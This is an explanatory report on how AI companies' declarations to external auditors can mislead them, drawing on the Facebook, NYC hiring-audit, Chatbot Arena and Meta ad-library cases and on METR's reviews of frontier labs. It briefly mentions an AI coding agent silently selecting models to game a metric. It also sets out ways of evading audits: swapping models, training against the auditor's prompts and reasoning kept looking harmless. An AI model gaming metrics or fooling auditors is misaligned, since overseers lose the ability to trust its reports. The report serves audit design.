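# Can AI companies be trusted to declare honestly what they offer for external audit?

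## What does an AI company declare to an external auditor?

In an external audit of an AI company, people who do not work for the company examine its models, records and working practices. Customers, investors, insurers and governments want such audits so they don't have to rely on the company's own account of how safe and secure its systems are. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

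An AI company being audited, or auditee, gives the auditor a declaration of which assets it has and which of them it offers for audit. An asset is anything an audit could examine, such as a model, a dataset, a log, a document or a member of staff. The auditor has to ask for this information because the company knows how many models it has trained, which of them its own staff use and where the records are, while the auditor knows almost none of this at first. If the declaration is wrong, the auditor can examine everything in it carefully and still reach a wrong conclusion about the company.

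*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Part of the work is evaluation, which means measuring something, such as how well a model writes code that breaks into computers. The rest is verification, which means checking a particular claim, such as the company's figure for the computing power used in a training run.

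A company's own tests may use the same techniques as an external audit, usually with far better access. But the company then designs and grades the tests, decides what to publish, and makes money if the model ships on time. A one-off outside evaluation removes that conflict of interest but covers less, typically one model shortly before release. It can also be very short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fuller audit also examines the company, including what else it runs, who approved the release, and what happened the last time something went wrong.

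The line between an audit and other kinds of assessment is blurred in practice. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the non-profit research group METR, distinguishes periodic risk assessments, reviews of assessments that developers wrote themselves, and evaluations of single models. METR's periodic assessments come closest to an audit. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally.

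Governments also do some of this work. The United States signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Brundage and colleagues observe that private evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

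### What there is to examine

Brundage and colleagues give a non-exhaustive list of 37 sources of information an auditor might want. Models are the obvious entries and the easiest to undercount, because a frontier company rarely has just one. During a training run, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which the company can run later. A late checkpoint may become a large public version, a cheaper and faster one, a preview for a business partner, and variants with different guardrails for single customers or government agencies. Other models never reach a customer. Researchers experiment on them, or staff use them to write code, sometimes with wider permissions than the public product has. A company's own use of a model, often before or without public release, is called internal deployment, and it can do harm even if nobody outside the company uses the model.

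Auditors also ask for versions without safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. When the released model declines to help with a cyberattack, the auditor cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or its refusal training is hiding it. Testing the helpful-only version gives the auditor a much better idea of what the model can do.

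A company also declares its records. Training data show which dangerous subjects a model could have learned about. Compute records show which chips ran, when, and on what job. An auditor can add up the compute used in the declared training runs and compare the total with the compute records. This check is known as compute accounting, but it relies on records that also come from the company. Incident logs cover what has already gone wrong. Meeting minutes, release checklists and messages approving exceptions help establish what managers knew before a launch.

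Access to staff may matter more than any of this. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor given a million documents is as stuck as one given none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says. An engineer may mention in conversation a model that isn't on any list. Managers may also sign representations, which are formal statements of fact, such as "We have trained no other model of this size", that the auditor relies on without checking.

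### How deep the auditor can look

For each model it offers for audit, the company also decides how much access the auditor gets. The terms for these levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them to AI.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. For example, they might ask for malicious code in two hundred different wordings and count how often the model complies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, which can help the auditor tell a refusal that almost didn't happen from one that was never in doubt. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights, which are the numbers set in training, and the activity inside the network as it runs. The auditor can then alter that activity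 to see whether a hidden ability surfaces. Casper and colleagues added the term "outside-the-box" access for documentation, source code, training data and the results of internal tests. As far as the public knew at the start of 2024, companies undergoing voluntary audits were giving auditors black-box access and a little documentation.

Charnock and colleagues build three access levels on this:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
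|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought and the ability to switch off safety filters | Basic facts on training data and safeguards; the company's assertions about its own test results |
| Access Level 2 | Grey-box: next-word probabilities, further training on the auditor's own data | Detailed account of how the company ran its tests |
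| Access Level 3 | White-box: full view of internal activity, with the ability to change it | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed breakdown of training data |

Levels 1 and 2 come with at least 20 business days, and Level 3 comes with more. In January 2026 they judged Level 2 clearly feasible for the companies, and wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

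An auditor sometimes gains more from extra queries or computing power than from deeper access to a model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as the auditor. They varied how far into a model the network could see, how many queries it got, and how large it was. One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. More queries and a larger network helped considerably, but seeing the classifier's internals hardly helped, which makes sense because the quantity being estimated is a difference between two averages of the outputs.

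In another task, the auditor asks for the model's answer to one input, and a dishonest developer sends back its answer to a different one. When it saw only the answers, the simulated auditor scored 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and extra queries or computing power did not help. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The models were toy classifiers with five input features, and the researchers chose swaps that would be hard to spot, so the 0.50 does not predict how an auditor would do with a large language model. It does show that a black-box auditor can be unable to detect a substitution.

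Detecting lies told by four open language models fell somewhere in between. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals scored 0.90 on average. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. However, even the best-equipped auditors averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from the training examples. Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can partly substitute for one another, depending on the task, which gives companies and auditors something to negotiate over.

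None of these experiments varied which models the auditor could see, and access levels don't determine that either. An auditor with Level 3 access to one model may know it extremely well and still not know that the company is running another.

### Complete, authentic, representative

For a declaration to be trustworthy, it must be complete, with nothing relevant left out. The assets shown to the auditor must also be authentic, meaning they are what the company says they are, and representative, meaning that what the auditor finds in them also holds for the assets not shown.

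Any one of these can fail while the others hold. If a company lists every model it has but offers only the best-behaved one for testing, the list is complete and the model is genuine, but a reader who takes the result as a verdict on the company will be misled. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness, and note that the favourable finding is still true. Authenticity fails if the auditor is given access to a more heavily filtered copy of the model than the one customers use. Completeness fails if the company shows genuine, typical examples of everything on its list, but the list omits last month's training run. Brundage and colleagues call the difficulty of confirming that nothing has been left out the "completeness problem". They treat it as the core difficulty for audits at the upper end of their AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit gives.

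The word "relevant" leaves some room for interpretation. No auditor wants an inventory of ten thousand checkpoints from an abandoned experiment, so someone has to decide what counts as relevant. If the company decides alone, the auditor has to trust that decision too.

Some gaps in a declaration are mistakes, so it would be unfair to treat them all as lies. For example, a project ends and its lead engineer leaves, but one customer's variant keeps running and nobody puts it on the list. Brundage and colleagues note that a company that cannot account for all of its computing power may be misleading its auditors, or may just have a poor grasp of its own activities.

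In other cases, the company openly withholds information and says why. Many of the reasons are good. Charnock and colleagues point out that next-word probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, that details of how safety filters fail would help attackers if they leaked, and that evaluators who work for several rival companies may carry know-how from one to another. Brundage and colleagues add privacy law, trade secrets, and export controls that can restrict what foreign nationals may see.

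People disagree about how far such reasons for withholding information should extend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish what they find. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not cut a finding merely for being unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves this right in its first proposal has already lost on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Both have a point, since the company would presumably decide what counts as proprietary. Still, an auditor who knows that something is missing can report the omission, and readers can give the findings less weight.

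The remaining case is deceit, in which the company knows that its declaration is false or incomplete and wants the auditor to believe otherwise. Financial auditors also distinguish fraud from error by intent. A list that omits a model looks the same whether the company forgot the model or hid it, so an auditor who later discovers the omission has to consult emails, logs and staff to learn which happened.

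### Twelve versions, three declared

Suppose a company has twelve versions of its model and declares three to an auditor: the public flagship, a cheaper version and one for programmers. The other nine are two earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, three customer variants, a partner preview, a research model and an internal coding agent with broad permissions. The auditor tests only the declared versions, and all three pass.

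The auditor knows that three models, which the company presented as the flagship, the cheaper version and the programmers' version, showed no failure under these tests, at this depth of access, during this period. If the tests are sound and the models are genuine, at least three of the company's twelve versions meet the standard. The auditor does not know whether these three are the copies now serving customers, whether the company has other versions, or whether any of those would pass.

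If three of the twelve versions are tested and all pass, how much the auditor can infer about the other nine depends on who chose the three. Suppose for simplicity that the test never errs. If *r* of the twelve versions would fail and the auditor draws three at random, the chance that all three pass is the number of ways to pick three good versions, C(12 − *r*, 3), divided by the 220 ways to pick any three. If the company picks three that it knows will pass, the chance is 100% as long as at least three good versions exist.

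| Versions that would fail | All three pass, random draw | All three pass, company picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 38% | 100% |
| 6 | 9% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 100% |

When the company picks this way, a clean result is equally likely whether none of its versions is dangerous or nine are, so the result should not change the auditor's opinion of the nine undeclared versions. A company can pick this way without bad faith. It might declare its three public products because those are what customers use, but it has probably also done the most safety work on them, so the selection still leans toward safer versions.

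Most of the twelve versions may come from the same training run, so testing one gives some information about the others. But the results apply only to what the versions have in common, and these versions differ in their safeguards and permissions. The helpful-only version, for example, would fail a refusal test by design, however well the others did.

Testing randomly chosen versions gives the auditor only limited assurance. If seven or more of the twelve versions were bad, three chosen at random would all pass less than 5% of the time. But if only one were bad, the auditor would miss it three times in four, and even testing eleven versions would miss it one time in twelve. Random selection also requires a complete list. If the company lists only eight of the twelve versions, the other four cannot be chosen.

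## How can a declaration mislead an auditor, and when has this happened?

A declaration can mislead an auditor even if every item on it is accurate. The company may leave something out, show a different version from the one people use, or report only the best of many results. It may clean up the part of its system an inspector is about to examine, or change the system during or after the inspection. All of these have happened, though mostly outside AI safety audits, which are too new to have much of a record. The known cases involve social media data, hiring software and a public leaderboard for chatbots. Some were honest mistakes, and at least one looks deliberate.

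### Leaving things out

Brundage and colleagues trace portfolio blindness partly to auditors themselves. People tend to audit what is easiest to see, often without meaning to, and a flagship model is much easier to see than an internal research model or weights running in a customer's own data centre. Similarly, a company's public interface may have strong authentication and abuse monitoring while the servers that store the weights are poorly protected. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor checked. Studying the declared product more closely won't reveal this, so the auditor has to look at the rest of the company too.

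Facebook left half of its American users out of data it gave to outside researchers. The data, shared through a research consortium called Social Science One, showed how often people viewed, clicked on and shared web addresses. The US figures were supposed to cover all users, but The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that they covered only those who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. Researchers had by then used the data for two years.

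The omission mattered because the missing people clicked on fake news much less than the others did. When Allen, Mobius and colleagues re-ran their study after Facebook corrected the figures, the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7% (addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, 2022).

The researchers had seen a clue earlier, when they limited a separate panel from the research firm Nielsen to the same web addresses and the share was 7%. They had considered whether something like phone versus desktop use explained the gap. Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, was the first to spot the error. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021), the researchers' data did not match Facebook's own "Widely Viewed Content Report". An auditor can likewise compare an AI company's declaration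 with figures the company produced for another purpose.

Facebook had also openly left out addresses with fewer than 100 public shares. This omission distorted the results more than the hidden one. Without the threshold, only 2.5% of clicks in the Nielsen panel went to fake news. The threshold nearly tripled that share, while the hidden error raised the share by less than half. But researchers knew about the threshold and could correct for it.

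Allen and colleagues describe the exclusion of users as accidental, which fits the evidence, since the exclusion made Facebook look worse than it was. Morning Consult's opinion piece *Social Media Researchers Must Demand More Transparent Data Access* alleged that Facebook deliberately creates room for ignorance by circulating flawed data, but acknowledged that this could have been an honest mistake.

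New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers decide for themselves whether they have anything to declare. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So it can require an audit from one employer but not from another that uses the same software.

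For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found 18 audits. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or has an audit that it prefers to keep private. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", and it prevents outsiders from counting the employers that broke the law.

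The audits that employers did post were very favourable. They usually report impact ratios, the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a warning sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 ratios were that low. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covers and then did not post the audit. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. They could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

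Employers have a motive to withhold bad results. The law sets no pass mark, but a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone who sues for discrimination. A lawsuit can cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. This motive and the auditors' accounts make deliberate withholding plausible, but the researchers could not prove it from the published audits.

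A year later, audits were still hard to find. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116, published by November 2024 and covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier result. Many audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants, and tools that seemed to pass could often have fallen below 0.8 if the missing people were counted. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an employer may legally exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, as long as it discloses the choice.

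The city has not been good at finding problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the city's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same 32. Both groups started from audits that employers had published, so neither could have found an employer that wrongly decided it was exempt. The city has since agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which would be a better way to find such employers. The department in charge is also becoming more aggressive in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

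### Showing a different version

An auditor may also receive a different version of a model from the one the public uses, under the same name. This happened in April 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website run by the company LMArena. Visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site uses the votes to score each model. Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, rose to second place, but the released model confused users because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. A likely reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, was that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

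The score was genuine, but it came from a model that people could not use. Users noticed because they could compare it with the released version. An auditor who tests a model through a private connection before release has no released version to compare it with.

Meta did not hide the difference completely, since its launch material used the phrase about conversationality and it told critics that it experiments with many custom variants. But someone reading only the leaderboard would have missed the difference. Nobody has proven whether Meta wanted readers to confuse the two versions. The Arena's rules contributed to the problem because, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out, nothing guaranteed that a model on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public.

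### Picking the best of many

The Maverick entry was one of many. Singh and colleagues drew on about two million Arena votes and found that the site had let a few companies test variants privately and choose which to release. In one month before Llama 4 came out, Meta had 27 private variants on the site. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models in the Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after Cohere's model seemed to get fewer votes than its rivals.

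Reporting only the best result misleads even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company enters ten identical variants. Their scores differ only by random error, because different visitors vote on each one, and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores are right on average, but the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, so reporting only that score overstates the variant's quality by about 3 points (1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1).

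The gain grows slowly with the number of variants and in direct proportion to the noise:

| Equally good variants tested | Gain if noise is 2 points | Gain if noise is 8 points | Gain if noise is 54 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 63 |
| 10 | 3 | 12 | 83 |
| 20 | 4 | 15 | 101 |
| 27 | 4 | 16 | 108 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 | 121 |

On the scale used for such scores, a model with a 3-point lead over another would win about 50.4% of votes against it, an advantage too small to notice. With a 100-point lead, it would win 64%.

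The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* is partly about how much a company can raise its score by testing many variants. In one of the paper's simulations, a company that tested 20 variants gained about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal of that simulation, objects that the result depends entirely on the assumed amount of noise, and that the simulation did not use the statistical model behind the real scores. The rebuttal's own simulation of 50 identical entries gave an effect one-tenth as large.

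The rebuttal's point about noise is valid. Picking the best of 20 equally good variants would add 100 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 54 points. If each vote is like a coin toss between equally strong opponents, a score based on 2,000 votes has a standard deviation of roughly 8 points, and about 30,000 votes would reduce that to 2. So with 2,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 16 points too high.

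In practice, a company's variants differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten will score about 31 points above the average variant, and nearly all of that difference is real. If the company releases that variant, its score is almost right, but the public still knows nothing about the other nine. A company that tries enough variants may also end up with one that suits the Arena's voters especially well without being better at much else.

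LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. This disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, because a company could still enter dozens of models and release whichever scored highest, which encourages it to game the system. In a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena wrote that the resulting bias vanishes rapidly as new votes come in. It promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants. If a provider tests more than ten at once, LMArena will mark the score as provisional until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes.

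Fresh votes help correct an inflated score, because they are cast after the company has chosen its variant. If a variant's score was 12 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 would cut the error to about 6, assuming the site pools old and new votes equally. But fresh votes don't reveal the scores of the variants the company dropped. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has good uses. They want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of variants a company can test at once, perhaps at three. Meta seems to have done what the site allowed, and testing 27 variants does not show that it intended to deceive.

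The same problem would be worse in a safety test that a model either passes or fails. Say an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the company can run the test ten times in private and declare only a pass, the chance of at least one pass is 65%. An auditor could not interpret the declared result without knowing how many times the company ran the test.

### Cleaning what the inspector will look at

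Regulators and researchers can search Meta's public Ad Library for fraudulent advertisements. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) recount a 2025 Reuters investigation into how Meta dealt with regulators in Japan who were searching the library for scams. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up.

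The regulators used searches to sample Meta's advertising. Once Meta removed exactly the scams that those searches would find, the results no longer represented the rest of its ads, and scams that used other words or other celebrities could stay up. Godinot and colleagues say this let Meta avoid a crackdown without paying for systematic checks on advertisers.

In Meta's favour, the ads it deleted were scams, and removing them protected some users. But this case looks more deliberate than the others, because Meta had to find out what the regulators were searching for and act on it. The regulators could have caught the difference by trying new search terms or asking ordinary users to record the ads in their feeds.

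An AI company is in a good position to do something similar. When an auditor tests a model that runs on the company's servers, the company can usually see every prompt. It could train the model to refuse those prompts and close variations on them, so that the model would do well on a repeat of the test but remain unsafe on other prompts. It could also leave the model unchanged and alter only the answers the auditor receives. A company might even train the model this way in good faith, by fixing the failures an auditor reported and assuming that this fixed the underlying problem.

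### Changing the system during or after the study

An audit can also be right about a system that has since changed. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. A company can change how its system behaves without altering the audited model, by rewriting the model's standing instructions, relaxing a filter, connecting a new tool, adding memory, or sending some users' requests to a different model. Some changes apply only to certain users or at certain times of day. The auditor may also have tested a staging copy, set up for trials before launch, whose settings never matched those of the public service.

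Drift does not require bad intent, since companies often change their products for ordinary reasons. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, withdraw it automatically when those conditions change, and monitor the live service continuously. Without monitoring, an auditor cannot tell whether a company relaxed a filter the day after the tests ended.

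Changes during a study are harder to deal with because they can affect the measurements themselves. Godinot and colleagues cite a study of polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm being studied changed without notice. If Facebook's ordinary feed changes halfway through an experiment comparing it with an alternative, the result mixes two comparisons and may not apply to either version of the feed. Godinot and colleagues list the case as a practical difficulty and do not allege that Facebook meant to affect the outcome. With a dated record of changes, the researchers could have analysed the two periods separately.

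### Choosing among equally accurate models

In all of these cases, an outsider who saw more of the company's data, models or settings would have noticed something wrong. But *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of manipulation that can go undetected even when the auditor has the real model and the code and data used to produce it.

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individuals. One might approve a loan application that the other refuses. A company that wants a certain answer can look for an accurate model that produces it. For example, a lender in a dispute with a customer could look for a model that refuses that customer, and then truthfully say that the model is as accurate as any other.

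Chou and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. In hard manipulation, the company trains a model normally and then edits its parameters to change the prediction it cares about. In soft manipulation, it trains many reasonable models and keeps one that gives the prediction it wants. In both cases the final model has to be nearly as accurate as a reference model, which represents an honest analyst's choice. Its error on data held back from training can be at most (1 + ε) times the reference model's, where ε is usually 1%. The error measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

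**Hard manipulation.** The researchers prove that, in a sufficiently flexible model, a company can change any one prediction without affecting the others. Many models compute a list of features φ(x) for each person x, multiply the features by weights θ, and convert the total into a probability. Changing the weights by *d* shifts a person's total by *d* · φ(x). The company needs a *d* that makes this shift large for the target and zero for everyone else in the scored data. Such a *d* exists if the target's features are not a weighted sum of other people's features, which is usually true when the model has more weights than there are people in the data.

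They tested this on four datasets common in fairness research. HELOC covers about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit, COMPAS covers 5,278 criminal defendants in Florida, Adult covers 48,842 people in the 1994 US census, and the German credit data cover 1,000 borrowers. The models were sets of decision trees. Across all four datasets, they could reverse the decision on any one person in the validation data, with a single exception, while leaving the predictions for others unchanged and keeping the error within 1% of the reference model's.

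Extreme changes were sometimes harder. A prediction could be pushed to 0.9 or 0.1 for 99.9% of people in HELOC and Adult and 91% in COMPAS, but for only 30% in the German data. The German validation set had 200 people, so one large error used up most of the allowance.

Hard manipulation can leave traces in the model file. The COMPAS model had 24,000 trees with 616,100 adjustable values, over a hundred for each defendant in the dataset. An auditor who saw the file might well ask why the model was so large, but one who could only send queries would not know its size.

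To study **soft manipulation**, the researchers simulated an honest developer, who tried at least 600 candidate models on each dataset and kept the most accurate. A motivated developer trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models, varying the model type, settings, data preparation and random starting point. For each person, the researchers checked whether any of these models was accurate enough to pass and reversed the honest developer's decision.

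| Dataset | Prediction | Reversible, ε = 0.1% | Reversible, ε = 1% | Reversible, ε = 5% | ε = 1% with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Serious late payment | 0% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | Rearrest within two years | 25.4% | 38.4% | 75.8% | 22.9% |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 1.7% | 4.6% | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| German credit | Good or bad credit risk | 41.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% | 35.0% |

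The extra checks test how well the model ranks people and whether its probabilities are too high or too extreme. For three of the datasets, they also test its impact ratio, which Local Law 144 requires employers to report. These checks reduce the problem but don't remove it. The company may need a different model for each person, so the percentages don't mean that one model could reverse all of those decisions together. Soft manipulation is therefore most useful to a company that cares about a single case, as in a lawsuit.

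### When nobody can check the answer

Chou and colleagues also manipulated an estimate of how much climate change contributes to extreme wildfires in California. They used records of 17,910 days of fire between 2003 and 2020, including 380 days on which a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. A model trained on these records predicts how often such growth would have happened in a pre-industrial climate. If *p*₀ is the observed frequency and *p*₁ the predicted one, the share of the risk due to climate change is 1 − *p*₁/*p*₀. With the reference model, this share was 0.32.

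The researchers could get anything from −0.11 to 0.48 by training many models and choosing among them. A negative number means that climate change made extreme fires less likely. With the extra checks, the range was 0.01 to 0.32, so a company facing a claim for damages could still reduce its apparent contribution almost to zero. Editing the parameters directly gave a range of −15.3 to 1.0, or 0.04 to 1.00 with the extra checks. The figure of −15.3 is absurd, since it would mean that climate change had made extreme fires about 16 times rarer, but it shows how little the accuracy test constrained the answer.

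The accuracy test is weak here because it checks the model only against days that happened, while the disputed figure depends on fires in a hypothetical pre-industrial California with today's landscape. Results for single days were even easier to manipulate. On 89% of the 380 days of extreme growth, at least one acceptable model reversed the direction of the effect, and on 72% one did so even with the extra checks. On 69% of days, some acceptable model put the share above 0.5, the usual legal threshold for "more likely than not", so plaintiffs as well as defendants could use the method.

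One possible defence is an existing algorithm called Reconcile, which finds the cases where two models disagree and corrects whichever model fits the observed outcomes less well. Chou and colleagues tried it on the four datasets from their earlier tests. It resolved most disagreements, but a manipulator still did better than chance. In COMPAS, both corrected models gave the reversed decision for 31% of people when the manipulator chose the competing model, and for 7.5% when a model of similar accuracy was chosen at random. In HELOC, the figures were 6.5% and 1.1%. Part of the gap arises because the manipulator picks a model that disagrees with the reference model, while a random model often agrees with it. The researchers include this effect on purpose, because the manipulator's advantage is being able to find such a model.

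### What disclosure catches

How much an auditor can detect depends on what the company has to hand over. Chou and colleagues work through four levels, each of which adds to the one before:

| What the auditor receives | Edited parameters (hard) | Choice among many models (soft) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The above, plus black-box testing | Missed | Missed |
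| The above, plus training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| The above, plus a plan for the model search, registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

Documentation fails to reveal the manipulation because the company can truthfully describe an edit as "post-processing" and a search as "model selection". Black-box testing fails because the manipulated model answers every query consistently. With the data and code, the auditor can retrain the model, and an edited model will not match the result. But a model that the company selected but didn't edit will match, because it came from that code and data. The company has left out only the models it rejected, and an auditor who doesn't know about them has no reason to think anything is missing.

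The table is based on the assumption that companies will describe things vaguely but not falsify them, because they don't want to be caught lying. If a company is willing to forge its records, even the training data and code might not reveal that a model was edited. The last row also depends on when the company registers its plan, since it could run its search privately first and then register a plan that leads to the model it already wants.

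Chou and colleagues show that this kind of manipulation is possible but do not claim to know how often it happens. Their experiments used tables of data, and they note that language models may behave differently. They also point out that it can happen unintentionally. A developer might ask an AI coding agent to improve some measure and get back a model that the agent edited or selected to score well on it, without knowing how many other models the agent tried. The developer could then make an honest declaration that still misleads the auditor.

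Existing rules would catch little of this manipulation. The researchers examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, and 11 court rulings, in ten areas that include insurance, credit scoring and forensic DNA analysis. Every area requires some documentation, and most allow a regulator or court to ask for data or source code. None requires a plan registered in advance, though some scientists register one voluntarily. Local Law 144 guarantees disclosure only of documentation, with black-box testing in some cases, so an employer or its software supplier could use either kind of manipulation and pass.

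## How much do outside evaluators of frontier AI companies take on trust?

Evaluators of the leading AI companies saw far more in late 2026 than in mid-2025, but the companies still chose what to show them. Most of the public evidence comes from METR, which has tested models before release, reviewed companies' risk reports and worked inside Anthropic for weeks at a time. METR also discloses a good deal about what it could not see and what it agreed to leave out.

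### Testing one model, reviewing one report

In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR could give the model tasks and read its reasoning, but could not directly see how OpenAI had trained it. For such facts, it used an "assurance checklist" of points about the model that OpenAI confirmed. These confirmations were effectively representations, and a false one could undermine the tests themselves. For example, if a company had trained a model to keep its written reasoning looking harmless, an evaluator would learn little from reading it.

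The public could not read the assurances in full. Lucas Sato of METR said the published version left out details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

METR usually needs the company's cooperation to evaluate a model. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, it did 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody outside the company can test a closed model before release unless the company lets them.

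Anthropic also asked METR to review risk assessments that Anthropic had written itself. The first, a pilot in summer 2025, covered sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It removed some text from the public version, either because the text could help people misuse AI or because it was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify publishing (Anthropic, 2025). METR and a team inside Anthropic saw all of the removed text, and Anthropic asked METR to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. Anthropic's technical staff could also read the full version. This is a useful safeguard, because a false statement in the report would have had to get past many people able to recognise it.

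Anthropic supplied internal materials, written answers and staff interviews for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR did a similar review of two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also had its own evidence, including a measurement of how long a software task the model could complete.

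A reviewer with this kind of access can compare the public report with the private one and look for flaws in the argument. Omissions from the private report are much harder to detect, because the reviewer would have to think of the right question and get a truthful answer.

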